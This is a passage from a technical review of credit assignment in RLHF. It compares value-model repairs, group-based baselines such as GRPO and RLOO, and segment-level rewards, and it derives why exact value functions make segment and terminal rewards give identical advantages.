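Here the ordinary value model performed clearly better than chance, unlike the one in *TPPO*. This one had trained on a frozen policy, and the test compared alternative segments, which is closer to what an advantage measures than comparing successive points in one response. A value model can apparently learn something useful about alternatives while still missing how value rises and falls within a single solution.

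GenAC also improved the policy slightly. After 200 training steps, its average over six mathematics tests was 51.9%, compared with 50.9% for VC-PPO. The VC-PPO figure is the mean of three runs, which ranged from 50.4% to 51.2%, while the GenAC figure comes from one run. Shan and colleagues estimate that each GenAC training step takes about 2.1 times as much computation as a PPO step. They point out that using fewer or longer segments would reduce the computation, and that GenAC's lead was still growing in the second half of training. A longer comparison, with the same total computation for each method, would show whether GenAC still does better.

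### One network for reward and value

Most of these experiments reward answers that a program can check. Ordinary RLHF instead uses a learned reward model, which is already in memory, and using the same network to predict values would save a good deal of computation. Standard reward models are unsuitable for this because training uses only their output at the last token.

Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, measured how well reward models can tell which of two responses people preferred after reading only the first half of each. Most standard reward models did little better than guessing. Nikulkov's method, temporally coherent reward modelling (TCRM), adds two terms to the usual preference loss. If $r_k$ is the output after token $k$ and $r_K$ is the final score, the added terms for each response are

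$$0.1\sum_{k=1}^{K}(r_{k-1}-r_k)^2+0.01\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}(r_k-r_K)^2.$$

Training treats the later output in each bracket as a fixed target, so the first term moves each output towards the next one, like a value target at $\lambda=0$, and the second moves it towards the final score, like a target at $\lambda=1$. Either term alone would be smallest if each output equalled the expected final score given the text so far.

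| Starting model | Standard, half the response | TCRM, half the response | Standard, full response | TCRM, full response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0% | 63.5% | 83.9% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0% | 74.3% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1% | 84.7% | 92.6% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1% | 88.9% | 93.5% | 93.6% |

The abstract reports an improvement from 50% to 88.9%, but the standard version of the best model already scored 60.1%. The weights also affect accuracy. When Nikulkov used only the second term and raised its weight to 1, accuracy on full responses fell from 92.6% to 72.8%.

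A network that accurately distinguishes preferred from rejected responses halfway through may still predict values poorly in PPO. It learns how responses in the preference data tend to continue, but PPO needs predictions based on how the current policy will continue. Comparing two responses may also be easier than predicting values, because when the responses come from different writers, style alone can show which is better. Nikulkov found that the network's outputs only approximated the expected final score, and tended to be too low early in preferred responses and too high early in rejected ones.

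Nikulkov then ran PPO on Llama 3.1 8B with a learned preference reward. Using one frozen TCRM network as both reward model and value model cut peak memory per GPU from 75.1 to 54.8 gigabytes (27%) and the time per training step from 66.4 to 54.1 seconds (19%). A second version kept the reward model frozen and trained a small set of extra weights to turn it into a value model. It saved the same memory but took 2% longer per step than ordinary PPO.

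A language model compared responses from this second version and ordinary PPO on 1,000 prompts. It chose the TCRM policy's response in 33.7% of cases and the ordinary PPO policy's in 34.3%. In the rest, the result was a tie or depended on the order in which the responses were shown. For the frozen version, the evidence of equal quality comes from a separate reward model's scores.

TCRM therefore made training more efficient but did not measurably improve the judged quality of responses. Its value model was accurate from the first step, while the ordinary one needed 20 to 30 steps to catch up. The settings may explain why this early accuracy did not improve quality. Nikulkov used $\lambda=1$, at which errors in the value model do not bias the policy gradient, and responses of at most 1,024 tokens. Pausing the policy for 25 steps while the ordinary value model caught up led to lower scores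 than training both from the start, because the policy learned nothing from those 25 batches. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, which used longer responses and a lower $\lambda$, training the value model first was essential.

Nikulkov put the KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward, so the value model did not have to predict future penalties for drift. Yuan and colleagues used no KL penalty, and neither did *TPPO*. These tests therefore do not show how well the repairs would work with the penalty in the reward, as is usual in RLHF.

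### Training without a value model

GRPO and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Ahmadian and colleagues proposed for RLHF, sample several responses to each prompt and compare their rewards. For response $i$ in a group of $n$, Shan and colleagues give the advantages as

$$\hat A_i^{\text{GRPO}}=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},\qquad \hat A_i^{\text{RLOO}}=R_i-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j.$$

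GRPO and RLOO give every token in a response the same advantage. If one of four responses is correct, GRPO gives its tokens an advantage of 1.73 and the tokens of each wrong response −0.58, while RLOO gives them 1 and −0.33. Within one prompt, the two methods differ only by a constant factor. Across prompts, GRPO gives more weight to rare outcomes because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. It gives a single correct response out of 16 an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 for each correct response when half are correct.

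With $\lambda=1$ and a terminal reward, PPO's advantage is $R-V(s_t)$. RLOO replaces $V(s_t)$ with the average reward of the other responses, which is an unbiased estimate of the value at the prompt. PPO can do better only if its value model learns something about how the chance of success changes *within* the response. If the value model predicts the direction of these changes correctly only half the time, the simpler estimate may be just as good. It also takes less compute. Shan and colleagues estimate that a GRPO step needs about 0.6 times as much as a PPO step.

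Another option is to keep the value model but stop bootstrapping. *VAPO* describes Open-Reasoner-Zero, an open-source project by Hu and colleagues (2025), as PPO with observed returns in place of GAE, which is equivalent to setting $\lambda$ to 1. It reports that the project's results are comparable to those of GRPO and DAPO, which have no value model. *VAPO* proposes a competing method, but the PPO baseline in *TPPO* supports its account. With $\lambda=1$, plain PPO did not collapse and came within about a point of GRPO. The collapse that Yuan and colleagues observed therefore seems to come from combining a poor starting value model with a low $\lambda$, not from PPO in general.

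The direct comparisons are as follows. The last column shows the method that each paper proposes.

| Comparison | Without a value model | Earlier forms of PPO | Proposed method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, AIME 2024, 32B | GRPO 35.8% | PPO 5.6% | VC-PPO 41.9% |
| Yue and colleagues, AIME 2024, 32B | DAPO 50% | PPO 5% | VAPO 60% |
| *TPPO*, seven mathematics tests, 4B | GRPO 35.4% | PPO 34.6%, VAPO 32.0% | TPPO 41.6% |
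| *TPPO*, seven mathematics tests, 8B | GRPO 38.5% | PPO 37.5%, VAPO 37.6% | TPPO 45.9% |
| Shan and colleagues, six mathematics tests, 8B | GRPO 50.0%, RLOO 49.9% | VC-PPO 50.9% | GenAC 51.9% |

Each proposed method outperforms the alternatives in its own paper, but the earlier repairs lose most of their advantage when other researchers test them. VC-PPO beat GRPO by 6 points in its own paper but by only 1 point in Shan and colleagues' experiments. VAPO beat DAPO by 10 points in its own paper but scored below GRPO in both comparisons in *TPPO*.

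Scale may explain some of this, since the original experiments used a 32-billion-parameter model and the later ones used models of 4 or 8 billion. Settings also differ. Shan and colleagues list a single $\lambda$ of 1 for their training runs, so their version of VC-PPO apparently lacked the lower policy $\lambda$ that had raised the AIME score by about 12 points. In *VAPO*, removing the extra imitation of correct responses reduces the lead over DAPO from 10 points to 4, so the value model probably accounts for much less than the full lead.

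The comparisons provide some evidence that value models help on long mathematics problems, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Wei and colleagues found that GRPO catches up as batches grow, which suggests that the benefit also depends on how many responses each update uses. All the results in the table come from answers that a program can check. A learned preference reward gives a continuous score, often to much shorter responses, and Nikulkov's experiment with such a reward did not include GRPO or RLOO.

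## Where segment rewards come from, and what training on them achieved

A value model trained only on final scores has to learn from them which parts of a response were good. Segment rewards can supply some of that information directly, but they require a way to score each sentence or step. Researchers have produced these scores by asking people to mark errors, running a classifier on unfinished text, training a model on preferences between whole responses, dividing up a single score, or testing how often a partial solution leads to the right answer. Most of these experiments changed the quality of the scores as well as their timing, so it is hard to tell how much the timing helped.

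### Errors marked by people

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to answer factual questions from Wikipedia passages and paid workers to mark its mistakes. Workers could mark a span of text as irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, or as stating a fact that was wrong or unsupported by the passages. They also noted whether the answer left out information from the passages, and wrote a corrected version.

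Two workers who labelled the same 300 answers rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed much more often on whether a clause or sentence contained an error. Wu and colleagues therefore trained three reward models, each for a different segment length.

| Reward model | Scores each | Agreement between workers | Accuracy | Weight in PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | 83% | 69.6% | 0.3 |
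| Factuality | sentence | 92% | 77.8% | 0.5 |
| Completeness | whole answer | 85% | 70.9% | 0.3 |

The relevance and factuality models output +1 if they find no error and −1 if they find one. The completeness model is trained on pairs of answers and outputs a continuous score, so its accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the more complete answer the higher score.

Write $R_k(x,y,j)$ for the score that reward model $k$ gives to segment $j$, $w_k$ for the model's weight and $T_j^k$ for the position of the segment's last token. The reward for each token is then

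$$r_t=\sum_k\sum_j \mathbb{1}(t=T_j^k)\,w_k\,R_k(x,y,j)-\beta\,\ell_t,$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 at the last token of the segment and 0 everywhere else, and $\ell_t$ is the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model. Most tokens receive only the drift penalty. The rest of PPO stays the same.

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a two-sentence answer about boiling water at high altitude. The first sentence wrongly claims that water takes longer to boil there, and the second correctly states that it boils at a lower temperature. Without the drift penalty, the last token of the first sentence gets 0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for factuality, or −0.2 in total. The last token of the second sentence gets 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness, or 1.1 in total. The return is therefore 0.9 from the first token of the answer and 1.1 from the first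 token of the second sentence.

In the same illustration, a reward model trained on preferences gives the whole answer −0.35, whereas the segment scores have a positive total. The segment scores measure different things from the preference score, so they do not add up to it.

The policy was T5-large (about 770 million parameters), which had first been trained on 1,000 human-written answers. The reward models were trained on about 2,800 further examples. For comparison, the same workers chose between pairs of whole answers, and Wu and colleagues ran ordinary RLHF on those preferences. Both kinds of labelling took about six minutes per question.

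In a human evaluation on 200 questions, raters preferred the answers from the policy trained on segment rewards in 30.5% of cases (61) and those from ordinary RLHF in 24.5% (49), with ties in 45%. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur roughly 30% of the time. The evidence that segment rewards led to more complete answers is stronger. Raters found the segment-trained policy's answers more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, a gap that would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. They also found fewer factual errors and less irrelevant or repeated text in that policy's answers.

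However, the preference reward model picked the preferred answer in only 57.2% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%, so ordinary RLHF was training on a very poor reward. The segment-trained policy might have done just as well if PPO had placed the sum of the three models' scores on the last token, but the experiment did not include that comparison.

### A toxicity classifier on unfinished text

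A second experiment by Wu and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of when rewards are given. They trained GPT-2 large to continue prompts without producing toxic text. A public classifier, the Perspective API, rated toxicity from 0 to 1. In the ordinary version, the reward was 1 minus the toxicity of the finished text. In the segment version, the classifier scored the text so far after every sentence, and the sentence's reward was the toxicity before it minus the toxicity after it.

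Suppose the toxicity is 0 before the response starts and then 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5 after its three sentences. The segment rewards are −0.1, −0.5 and +0.1, totalling −0.5, while the ordinary reward is 0.5. The intermediate readings cancel, so the two totals differ by the same constant for every response. Both versions therefore rank finished responses identically, and the segment version only gives PPO earlier information about which sentence was toxic.

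| GPT-2 large | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| One reward at the end | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| A reward after each sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

The toxicity figure is the highest score among four responses to each prompt, averaged over prompts. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger GPT-2 model predicts the text, so lower perplexity suggests more fluent writing. Toxicity also fell faster during training with sentence rewards, although each response required more calls to the classifier.

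The results are averages over three runs, but the same classifier provided the reward and measured the result, so part of the improvement could come from text that the classifier underrates. The runs also differed in more than reward timing, because Wu and colleagues searched the same ranges of settings for both versions and chose the best settings for each.

| Task and reward | $\lambda$ | $\beta$ |
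|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, one reward at the end | 0.99 | 0.3 |
| Toxicity, sentence rewards | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| Questions, one preference score | 0.99 | 0.2 |
| Questions, segment rewards | 0.95 | 0.3 |

In the toxicity experiment, the run with one reward had three times the drift penalty $\beta$ of the other run, on a reward of about the same scale, so it was less free to move away from toxic text. Wu and colleagues found that a larger $\beta$ made the text more fluent but more toxic. They chose settings that gave the two versions similar perplexity, which makes the comparison fairer than the values of $\beta$ suggest. With a smaller penalty, the run with one reward would probably have become less toxic, but its text was already the less fluent of the two.

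The values of $\beta$ for the question-answering runs are not comparable, because rewards from several segments can add up to much more than one preference score. A $\beta$ of 0.3 in the segment-reward run may therefore restrain the policy less than 0.2 does in the ordinary run. In both experiments, $\lambda$ also differs between the runs, and a smaller $\lambda$ may suit segment rewards because the next reward is closer. Each comparison is therefore between two tuned systems, and neither shows the effect of changing only where the reward is placed.

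Both experiments are also old, and their policies had fewer than a billion parameters. The policies wrote at most 48 tokens in the toxicity task and 200 in the question-answering task. Credit assignment is much easier at those lengths than in a reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens.

### Segment scores learned from whole-response preferences

Marking errors requires new labels and new error categories for each task, whereas large collections of preferences between whole responses already exist. In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) use about 700,000 such preferences to train a reward model that scores short segments.

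The method first divides the response into segments. A copy of the language model from before reinforcement learning predicts each token of the response, and a token starts a new segment if the entropy of its prediction is above a cutoff. In "New South Wales", for example, "Wales" is easy to predict after "New South", so it stays in the same segment. The word after the name is harder to predict and may start a new one. The main experiments use a cutoff of 1.75, which, assuming natural logarithms, is about the entropy of an even choice among six tokens. Cutoffs between 1.75 and 2.25 gave average segments of 10 to 22 tokens. Yin and colleagues also describe these segments as 3 to 7 words long, which would normally be fewer than 10 to 22 tokens.

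The reward model gives each segment a score, and the average over the response's $n$ segments serves as the score for the whole response:

$$e(x,y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}R(x,y,j).$$

Training then applies the usual preference loss to the difference in $e$ between the preferred response and the other one. The loss depends only on the averages, so segment scores of 2 and 0 fit any one response as well as 1 and 1. The reward model can learn to separate good segments from bad ones only because similar segments appear in many responses. If repeated sentences are more common in rejected responses, for instance, giving them low scores reduces the loss. In one example, the trained model gives low scores to repeated sentences about the causes of earthquakes, whereas a similar model trained to score single tokens gives some of the repeated words high scores.

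Before PPO uses the scores, the method normalises them by their position in the response. Suppose segments a quarter of the way through typically score 0.3 and final segments typically score 1. A score of 0.6 is then good early on but poor at the end. For a segment at relative position $p$, where $p=1$ is the end of the response, the method fits

$$\text{mean}(p)=w_\mu\log p+b_\mu,\qquad \text{std}(p)=w_\sigma\log p+b_\sigma$$

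on existing responses, then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. At the end of the response $\log p$ is zero, so the formulas reduce to two constants, as in ordinary RLHF.

Finally, the method spreads each segment's score evenly over its tokens, so each token in a five-token segment with a score of 1 gets a reward of 0.2. PPO maximises the sum of these rewards, but the reward model was trained on the average segment score, so the number of segments matters in policy training in a way it did not in reward model training.

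Yin and colleagues tested this on two models with 3.8 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. The table gives the percentage of responses that a language model judge preferred to those of a fixed reference model. The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for response length, unlike the Arena-Hard figures.

| Starting model and test | Before PPO | Whole-response reward | Token rewards | Segment rewards |
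|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini, AlpacaEval | 18.89 | 27.05 | 27.82 | 31.05 |
| Phi-3 mini, Arena-Hard | 25.1 | 31.3 | 27.2 | 34.0 |
| Phi-3.1 mini, AlpacaEval | 14.93 | 19.39 | 22.48 | 26.19 |
| Phi-3.1 mini, Arena-Hard | 14.5 | 19.5 | 23.2 | 28.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, AlpacaEval | 16.31 | 21.20 | 23.84 | 25.11 |
| Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard | 10.4 | 18.7 | 26.0 | 30.4 |

Segment rewards gave the best result in all six rows of the results tables. This is encouraging, but the tables give no ranges across runs, so it is unclear how meaningful the smaller gaps are. Further runs with Phi-3 mini show which parts of the method matter.

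| Version | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Characters per AlpacaEval response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-response reward | 27.05 | 31.3 | 2,164 |
| Full segment method | 31.05 | 34.0 | 2,257 |
| Segment scores averaged into one final reward | 27.15 | 30.9 | 2,079 |
| Whole-response reward model used on segments | 14.39 | 11.1 | 691 |
| No normalisation | 19.64 | 29.9 | 2,446 |
| Each score on the segment's last token | 25.98 | 39.1 | 2,666 |
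| Each score repeated in full on every token | 26.34 | 23.0 | 1,795 |

When PPO received the average segment score as one final reward, the improvement over ordinary RLHF disappeared. The reward model was the same as in the full method, so its scoring of whole responses cannot explain the improvement. This is better evidence for segment rewards than the question-answering experiment by Wu and colleagues. The comparison still does not completely isolate the effect of reward timing, because the final reward was an average, whereas the segment rewards were added up and normalised differently at each position.

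Rewarding segments is harmful if the scores are unreliable. Scoring segments with an ordinary reward model left the policy worse than before PPO, which fits Nikulkov's finding that most standard reward models do little better than guessing on half-finished responses.

Normalisation matters almost as much. Without it, segment rewards did worse than a single final reward on both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. Normalising every segment by the same overall mean and standard deviation did not fix this, with scores of 17.34 and 31.3 respectively.

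Placing each score on the segment's last token, as Wu and colleagues do, gave the highest Arena-Hard score, 39.1, but a length-corrected AlpacaEval score slightly below that of ordinary RLHF. Its responses were 23% longer than those from ordinary RLHF. Without the length correction, its AlpacaEval win rate was 34.53%, the same as for the full method. Whether segment-end rewards work well therefore depends on whether the longer responses were better or the judge favours length regardless of quality.

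Yin and colleagues also trained a model with what they call sentence rewards, and it scored 25.56 on AlpacaEval and 32.8 on Arena-Hard. Their sentence splitter also cuts at commas, colons and semicolons, so this tested clauses and does not show that whole sentences make poor segments.

### Dividing up one score

Keeping an ordinary reward model and dividing its single score among the tokens takes even less work. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) does this with the reward model's attention weights. To compute its output at the last token, a transformer combines information from all the earlier tokens, and the attention weights determine how much each one contributes. The method takes these weights from the last layer, averages them over its parallel attention heads and rescales them to sum to 1 over the response. Token $t$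 then receives $\alpha_t R$, where $\alpha_t$ is its weight and $R$ is the final score. A setting can leave part of the score on the last token.

The weights are already available from scoring the response, so the method adds almost no computation. But because the weights are never negative, every token's reward has the same sign as the final score. If the wrong answer to the Canberra question scores −1 and "Canberra" has an attention weight of 0.3, that token receives −0.3 even though it is correct.

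The experiments compared this method with ordinary RLHF and with spreading the score evenly over all tokens. The table shows the average reward during training, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Task and policy | Ordinary RLHF | Even spreading | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews, GPT-2 | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
| Summaries, GPT-J 6B | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
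| Dialogue, OpenLLaMA 7B | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |

In dialogue, spreading the reward evenly achieved 0.66 of the 0.77-point improvement, so most of the benefit did not come from identifying which words mattered. For film reviews, attention clearly helped, and spreading the reward evenly gave a lower average than ordinary RLHF. On AlpacaEval, a language model preferred the attention-trained dialogue policy to the ordinary RLHF policy 69.32% of the time, but that comparison did not include the policy trained with evenly spread rewards.

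Training stayed stable with both ways of spreading the reward when Chan and colleagues forced the film reviews to be longer, up to 140 to 160 tokens. Ordinary RLHF became unstable and more of its runs failed, though the runs that succeeded did about as well as those with shorter reviews. Spreading the score evenly adds no information, so it probably helped by bringing some of the reward closer to early tokens. Chan and colleagues did not search extensively for settings that might have stabilised ordinary RLHF, such as a larger $\lambda$.

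Chan and colleagues also argue that dividing the score cannot change which policy is best. They treat it as potential-based shaping, which assigns a number to every state and rewards each action with the change in that number. Over a complete response, these extra rewards add up to the difference between the first and last numbers. But the number must depend only on the text so far, and here it depends on the final score and the attention weights, which are known only once the response is complete. When the policy samples its text, the same beginning can lead to different endings, and the proof does not cover that case.

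This gap matters for PPO because a token gets credit only for rewards from its own position onwards. Suppose the policy can end a response with either of two words. The first gives the response a score of 1 and has an attention weight of 0.1, so it receives a reward of 0.1. The second gives the response a score of 0.8 and has a weight of 0.5, so it receives 0.4. PPO therefore favours the second word, although it leads to a worse response. The other 0.9 of the better score goes to earlier tokens, so it does not affect the choice of last word. The rewards in the toxicity experiment avoid this problem, since each depends only on the text up to that point. The effect may be small in practice, since the policies trained on attention-weighted rewards reached higher scores than the ordinary ones.

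Attention is also a poor guide to where errors are. Nikulkov tested several methods on ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. With 8-billion-parameter Llama models and no step labels, the attention method scored 24.7 out of 100 on F1, which combines two kinds of accuracy. Nikulkov's own method, TCRM, scored 44.9.

*SCAR* (2025) describes attention as a heuristic proxy for importance and proposes Shapley values instead. A segment's Shapley value is the average change in score when it is added to the segments before it, taken over every possible order of the segments. The value can be negative, so a harmful sentence can lose reward even in a good response. Calculating exact values for ten segments would require scoring 1,024 combinations, many of them broken text that the reward model rates unreliably.

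Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, question whether finer credit is better. People judge whole responses and their judgements are noisy, so dividing one score among hundreds of tokens may amplify the noise. *S2T-RLHF* proposes dividing the score first among sentences, then among the tokens in each sentence.

To measure a sentence's influence, the method replaces it with several alternatives and records how much the reward model's score changes. A rule from bargaining theory then turns the influences into positive numbers $u_i$, and sentence $i$ receives

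$$R_i=\frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}\,R.$$

A small network, trained alongside the policy, divides each sentence's share of the reward among its tokens, using a weight for each token. In practice, PPO uses these weights to scale the advantages and caps the scaling.

The sentence rewards add up to the original score, but they all have the same sign, as with attention. If the sentences' influences are unrelated, the bargaining rule makes each share proportional to the size of the influence, regardless of whether it raises or lowers the score. Suppose a response scores 3. Replacing its first sentence would lower the score by 2, and an equally large change to its second would raise it by 2. Both sentences would then receive 1.5, although the second one made the response worse. The main benefit Chen and colleagues claim is more stable training, and they describe preference alignment only as competitive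 with existing methods.

### Scores for steps in a mathematical solution

Much of the recent work on credit assignment concerns other kinds of task. Of the 56 core methods in Zhang's survey, which covers work up to July 2026, 21 are for reasoning, 31 are for agents or a mixture of tasks, and 4 are for several agents working together. When a task has a checkable answer, one can score a step without asking a person to judge it, by testing whether the solution can still succeed after that step.

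Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, cut solutions off after each step and had a language model complete each partial solution eight times. They labelled a step as good if at least one completion reached the correct answer. They then trained a reward model to predict this label, so it can score new steps without further completions.

Even weak steps often get a positive label. If only 10% of completions from a step succeed, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is 57%. At a success rate of 50%, it is over 99%. The label therefore identifies steps that ruin a solution but barely distinguishes a promising step from a mediocre one. Using the fraction of successful completions would preserve that distinction, but Wang and colleagues chose the yes-or-no label because it let them train the reward model like an ordinary language model.

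They then trained two policies with PPO, one with a reward after each step and the other with a single final score from a reward model trained on whole solutions. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Policy and test | Before PPO | One final score | Step scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, GSM8K (grade-school problems) | 66.6 | 70.8 | 73.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, MATH (competition problems) | 19.2 | 20.8 | 21.6 |
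| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 77.9 | 81.8 | 84.1 |
| Mistral 7B, MATH | 28.6 | 31.3 | 33.0 |

Step scores gave small but consistent improvements of 0.8 to 2.4 points over a single final score. However, the final score came from a learned model, which can score a solution wrongly, even though a program could have checked each answer against the correct one. Current training for mathematics usually uses such a program. The experiment does not show that step scores would help there, and adding them would introduce errors that the policy could exploit.

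The step scores also differ from the sentence rewards used in the toxicity experiment. A step's score estimates whether the solution can still succeed, which is close to what a value model predicts. PPO adds up these scores instead of rewarding only the changes between them, so a solution with more good steps can have a higher total reward.

TCRM is a newer method that also scores steps without step labels. Because it trains the reward model's output at every token to predict the final score, the change in output from one token to the next can serve as a reward. In Nikulkov's example, a model lists the first ten Fibonacci numbers but writes 10 instead of 8. The TCRM output falls sharply at the wrong number and partly recovers over the later numbers, which are correct, while an ordinary reward model's output jumps up and down throughout.

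Nikulkov suggests adding up these changes over a sentence or step, since the changes at single tokens may be too noisy to use. If the initial output is zero, the segment rewards would sum to the final score. Unlike rewards made by dividing the score according to attention, they could be negative within a good response, and each would depend only on the text so far.

The scores may not yet be accurate enough for this. On ProcessBench, a 72-billion-parameter reward model trained on step labels scored 78.3, compared with 44.9 for TCRM. That model also had nine times as many parameters as TCRM, so the labels may account for only part of the gap. Nikulkov's PPO experiments did not use the changes in TCRM's output as segment rewards.

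## What segment rewards do to value targets and advantages

When a response gets only one final score, the value model has to predict the whole score, including the part that finished sentences have already decided. With segment rewards, it predicts only the rewards still to come. If the value model were exact, PPO's advantages would be the same either way. Real value models make errors, and segment rewards can help by replacing part of a prediction with an observed score.

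### What the value model has to predict

Suppose a response has three 20-token sentences that score +1, −1 and +1. PPO can receive these scores at tokens 20, 40 and 60, or their total of 1 at token 60. In this example, each score is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and is decided by the sentence's last token, so earlier text doesn't help predict it. The example leaves out the drift penalty.

| Before tokens | Observed return, terminal reward | Exact value, terminal reward | Observed return, segment rewards | Exact value, segment rewards |
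|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 21–40 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 41–60 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

*TPPO* points out that a terminal reward gives every position in a response the same observed target, although the exact values differ. Here the exact value rises to 1 after the good first sentence and returns to 0 after the bad second one, so the value model has to evaluate the finished sentences to predict it. With segment rewards, the correct prediction is 0 throughout.

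Segment rewards make the function that the value model has to learn simpler, but they do not make the targets less noisy, since the observed return differs from the exact value by 1, 0 and 1 in both versions. Segment rewards supply the +1 for a good first sentence directly. With a terminal reward, a good first sentence leads to totals of 3, 1, 1 and −1 equally often, which average 1 with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The value model would therefore need around 200 responses with similar first sentences to estimate the average to within 0.1, or around 900 if each response had ten sentences.

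Scores usually don't average zero. If each sentence scores +1 with probability 0.75 and −1 otherwise, it adds 0.5 on average. With segment rewards, the exact value is 1.5 before token 20 and 1.0 after it, because one of the three expected rewards has arrived. The value prediction should fall at that point even if the sentence was good. A good sentence gives token 20 a TD error of 1 + 1.0 − 1.5 = 0.5, and a bad one gives it −1 + 1.0 − 1.5 = −1.5.

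### Why exact value functions give the same advantages

Let $\rho_t$ be the segment score that arrives with token $t$, which is zero for most tokens, and let

$$P(s_t)=\sum_{u<t}\rho_u$$

be the total already received. The derivation needs three assumptions: $\gamma=1$, the terminal reward $R$ equals the sum of the segment scores, and each score depends only on the text up to the end of its segment. The third assumption makes $P$ a function of the text so far. Both versions have the same drift penalties.

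In the terminal version, the scores of finished segments are still to come, while everything else is the same. The exact values therefore satisfy

$$V_{\text{term}}(s_t)=P(s_t)+V_{\text{seg}}(s_t).$$

For any token before the last, the TD error in the terminal version is

$$\begin{aligned}\delta_t^{\text{term}}&=-\beta\ell_t+V_{\text{term}}(s_{t+1})-V_{\text{term}}(s_t)\\&=-\beta\ell_t+P(s_{t+1})-P(s_t)+V_{\text{seg}}(s_{t+1})-V_{\text{seg}}(s_t)\\&=\rho_t-\beta\ell_t+V_{\text{seg}}(s_{t+1})-V_{\text{seg}}(s_t)=\delta_t^{\text{seg}}.\end{aligned}$$

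At the last token, the terminal version has a TD error of $R-\beta\ell_T-P(s_T)-V_{\text{seg}}(s_T)$. Since $R-P(s_T)$ is the last segment's score, the segment version has the same TD error here too. GAE is a weighted sum of TD errors, so the advantages are identical for every $\lambda$.

The derivation uses only the difference between the two value functions, so two inexact value models also give the same advantages if they make the same error at every position. Adding a constant to the terminal reward also changes nothing, because it raises every terminal value by the same amount.

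In the toxicity experiment by Wu and colleagues, each sentence's reward depended only on the text so far, and the sum of these rewards differed from the single full-text reward by a constant. So with exact value models, $\gamma=1$ and otherwise equal settings, sentence rewards could not have helped. The lower toxicity must come from errors in the value models, the different values of $\beta$ and $\lambda$, or chance.

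Errors in the value models are a plausible cause. To save memory, Wu and colleagues used value models smaller than the policies, with GPT-2 base for a GPT-2 large policy and T5-base for T5-large. With a terminal reward, the small GPT-2 value model had to estimate the toxicity of sentences that were already finished, whereas in the segment version the classifier measured it directly. Wu and colleagues list the effect of the value model's size as an open question.

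### Segment rewards as a better starting point

A similar result has long existed for simpler learners. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011; first published in 2003) compares two programs that use Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates of the expected return for each action in each state. The first program receives a potential-based shaping reward of $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ whenever it moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi(s)$ is a number assigned to state $s$. The second receives no extra reward, but its initial estimates for each state $s$ are higher than the first program's by $\Phi(s)$.

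Given the same experiences, the two programs make the same corrections to their tables throughout training. The proof is by induction: if all earlier corrections agree, the second program's estimates exceed the first's by $\Phi$, and the extra reward exactly offsets this difference in the next error. Most policies depend only on the differences between the estimated values of actions in the same state, so with these policies the two programs also behave identically. Wiewiora adds that the result extends to other TD methods and to eligibility traces, which combine errors over many steps much as $\lambda$ does in GAE.

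Giving segment scores early adds a reward of this kind, with $\Phi=P$. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) introduced the general form. So for a value table, segment rewards have the same effect as keeping the terminal reward and starting each prediction at the running total of the scores.

A neural network can reproduce this exactly if the program adds $P(s_t)$ to the network's output. The terminal target is also higher by $P(s_t)$, so the addition cancels in the loss and the gradients match those of the segment version. This would save no work, since it needs the same segment scores. An ordinary value model for a terminal reward lacks this addition and has to learn $P$ from the totals.

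Wiewiora's proof does not cover that case, because correcting a network's prediction for one text changes its predictions for others. Wiewiora leaves continuous states open but suggests that shaping may help a learner with a restricted state representation. A value model much smaller than the policy may be such a learner. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for the equivalence "unrealistically strict", and its own version assumes a fixed sequence of samples.

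If segment rewards act as a change to the initial value estimates, their benefit depends on what those estimates were. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that, for a program learning a route on a 25-by-25 grid, the speed of learning depended on the initial estimates even when $\Phi$ was set to the exact optimal values.

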